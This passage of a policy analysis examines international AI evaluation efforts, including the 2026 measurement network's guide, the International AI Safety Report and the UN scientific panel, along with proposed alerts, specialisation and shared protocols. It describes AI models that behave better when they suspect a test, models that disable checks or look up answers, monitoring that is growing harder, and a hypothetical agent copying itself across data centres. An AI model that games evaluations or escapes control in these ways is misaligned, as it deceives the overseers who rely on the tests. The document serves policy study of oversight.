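Individual member institutes have since offered their own answers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold hazardous data and successful jailbreaks. France's institute would start with the decision a test is meant to inform and ask which results would change that decision.

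Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guide, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade automatically. It explains how to choose a test, get a realistic performance from the model, keep records and look for faults, such as a model finding the answers online or disabling the check it is supposed to satisfy.

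The guide warns evaluators not to refine their instructions on the same questions that they use for the final score, because they might end up with instructions that work only for those questions. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for refinement and the rest for the final score. This makes the result less precise. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

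1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A score of 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, which rises to 11 points if the evaluator keeps only 50 questions for the final score. The guide describes the proportions as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. Getting enough questions is particularly difficult for dangerous subjects, because only a few experts can write good ones and governments may want to keep them secret.

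### How little of the work concerns extreme risks

Only the hacking tests covered anything close to an extreme risk. None of the joint exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it might escape human control.

The July guide leaves out the main methods for studying either question. It excludes human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with AI than with, say, an internet search. It also excludes tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Its advice applies to many tests of agents, but it leaves the problems specific to agents to other publications. Members say they will turn to agents next.

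There is a good argument for starting with simpler tests, since institutes that get different scores for school maths are not ready to compare results on pathogens. The network's choice of models is harder to defend as a first step. All the models it has named were free to download, so every institute could test the same ones without a company's permission, but they were not the most capable models available.

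Governments test the most advanced models separately, under arrangements with the companies that develop them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. A company that shows an unreleased model to one government may not want nine others to see the results, so the most important evidence is probably the least likely to reach the network.

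Smaller groups of countries may be able to share more of their sensitive information. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October 2026. They will share information on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Both belong to the network and to an older intelligence alliance, so they already have ways to handle each other's secrets.

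### Two scientific assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report gives governments another source of shared evidence about AI. It grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Around 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated advisers for the first full edition. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish.

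The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and ways to reduce them. These risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two short updates came out in late 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report. Like the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it describes policy options without recommending any.

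The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American officials said the UN was exceeding its role. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel's mandate covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, but excludes military uses.

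The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas of study, including education, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel warns that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, doubted that the forces driving AI would deliver its benefits.

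The panel released the report a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva where all member states could discuss it. A fuller report is due in 2027.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A British-led summit of selected countries | A General Assembly resolution |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
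| Experts | About 100, under one chair | 40, under two co-chairs |
| Pace so far | A full edition about once a year, with updates | A preliminary report within five months |
| Governments' part | Nominating advisers who comment | Voting on the members |

Both bodies work much faster than the climate panel, whose assessment rounds take six years or more, partly because governments don't approve their summaries line by line. This means a government with a stake in the subject can't delete a sentence, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved.

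The UN panel has more legitimacy with countries that had little say at Bletchley Park, since every member state could vote on it. The International AI Safety Report is better suited to extreme risks, which make up much more of its narrower subject. The UN panel's 40 members also have to cover schools, farming and culture. Agreement between the two about catastrophic risk is weaker evidence than it appears, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and both draw on the same research.

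The UN panel's independence is already in dispute. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products it assesses. Relatively few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for AI companies or received money from the same donors. A government that dislikes the 2027 report could use the panel's ties as a reason to reject it, even though the ties do not show that any finding is wrong. The climate panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only after the glacier error had damaged its credibility. The UN panel could avoid that delay by publishing each member's funding alongside the sections they wrote.

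Both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel lack the support of the United States, the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies. The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second, and it voted against the panel.

### What the network could become

Some researchers want each institute in the evaluation network to specialise. This has begun informally, with Singapore leading the work on languages and Britain the work on hacking. A small institute cannot hire experts in biology, computer security and persuasion, so it would gain from using other institutes' results. But specialisation can let errors go unnoticed. If only Singapore had tested Llama on maths, nobody would have noticed the faulty score. Institutes could keep most of the benefit if one member designed a test and a second repeated a sample of it.

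Others want the network to issue alerts about incidents. Every country can be using the same model on the same day, so a fault that one institute finds may already be affecting the other nine members. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention headlines about AI agents hacking governments, and the British institute had an incident during its own testing. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats with one another. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but neither arrangement warns all ten members.

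Computer security offers a precedent. In 1990, after self-copying programs had spread through early computer networks, response teams formed an international forum to help one another. Its members now label each warning to show how far the recipient may share it, so they can discuss a weakness before there is a fix. AI alerts would need similar labels, because an account of how a model helped with a weapon could give others instructions to follow.

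The network would also need to agree in advance on what triggers an alert, as the asteroid network did. Nobody can calculate the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster, so instead of a probability the network could use events that testers can observe, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission or a model helping novices complete a step in weapon-making that they had previously failed.

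A less ambitious reform would be to write shared protocols that specify exactly how to run a particular test. One institute could then trust another's result without repeating the whole test. The conditional AI treaty that Scholefield and colleagues outline would depend on such trust, since one country's verdict could stop a company in another. Developers would also know what to prepare for. But a company could train its model to do well on the published test without making it any safer, so members would have to agree on the method and keep the questions secret.

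### Why these reforms would be difficult

All three reforms need information that companies hold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. They think its access to models before release has come under threat. But the European Union's AI Act lets officials demand access to a model to evaluate it. Most members could share only what companies had chosen to show them.

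Methods also go out of date within months. In July 2025 the joint test found that giving a model a larger budget for each hacking task hardly helped. The guide published a year later refers evaluators to newer British research on hacking tasks, which found higher success rates with larger budgets. Anyone who had copied the earlier budget setting to test a more capable model could have underestimated the model's abilities. The network took about 20 months from its first meeting to produce its first guide, which mostly covers simpler tests than those agents now require. An online document that members revised every few months would suit the subject better than a series of finished guides.

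The members are also competitors. NIST promises that the American centre will advocate for US interests in the network, and several other members have AI companies to promote. An institute that found a serious fault in a domestic company's model would have reasons to tell the company first and its foreign colleagues later. Nuclear operators overcame a similar reluctance to share information because one company's accident could close every plant. An AI accident might likewise shut down the whole AI industry, but a company or country could hope to gain customers from a rival's failure.

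China's absence makes any alert system incomplete. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI. The G20 could reach the two countries that the network leaves out, China and India, because both are members. Krasodomski also thinks the plan needs American and Chinese support. Countries could start by each making their own promises, as they did at the nuclear summits.

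### When a model suspects a test

The tests also have a newer problem, which better cooperation would not remove. The network's July guide warns that a model may change its behaviour when something in its instructions suggests it is being tested. If it behaves better as a result, testers will think it is safer than it is.

Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *b* of cases when it thinks the situation is real, and in a smaller share *a* when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of the trials, testers will measure:

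*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

A model that misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test (*b*) and 1% of the time when it does (*a*) will appear to misbehave 5.5% of the time if it suspects half of the tests. If it suspects 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although its behaviour outside the tests has not changed.

Repeating the test in ten countries would not correct this error. Comparing results reveals mistakes when institutes make different ones, as they did with the maths problems. But if the model detects the same artificial setting everywhere, the institutes will all reach the same wrong answer and may become more confident in it. A widely used protocol could make this worse, because descriptions of it would probably end up in the training data for later models.

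The July guide tells evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that the model suspects it is being tested. It also warns that a model may suspect this without showing it in its output, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure such hidden suspicion. Institutes could reduce the problem by using records of real work as test material or by varying their tests between countries. If a model behaved much better in the familiar version of a test than in the unfamiliar ones, that difference would be a useful warning.

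Monitoring models while people use them could catch some of what the tests miss, but this is becoming harder too. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on tests of unreleased models and reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Which functions nobody performs

The AI bodies resemble the older ones only in part:

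| Body | Closest model | Main difference from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation network | Regular meetings of officials | Members also run tests together |
| International AI Safety Report | Standing scientific panel | Governments do not approve the summary |
| UN scientific panel, with the Geneva dialogue | Standing scientific panel | It covers benefits as well as risks, and reports within months |

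No international body for AI carries out peer inspection, in which foreign experts would visit an institute to check how it tests models, or a company to check how it guards them. The first joint test came closest, because three institutes shared their code with one another, but they examined only one set of results, for a model that anyone could download.

There is no shared warning and response system either. If an AI agent began copying itself between data centres in several countries, officials could phone colleagues they had met in Seoul or San Diego, but they would have no agreed threshold for an emergency, no common duty desk and no plan for who should ask which company to shut down which systems. Governments have not accepted any binding worldwide duty to test advanced models or to share the results with one another. EU law covers companies that offer models in Europe, but it does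 not oblige the United States or China to report anything.

The evaluation network also does not connect its work to national risk assessments. Its members measure what models can do, while other officials in the same governments estimate how likely an AI disaster is and how much harm it would cause. Interpreting results is outside the scope of the network's guide, so each government has to decide alone how a worrying score should change its plans.
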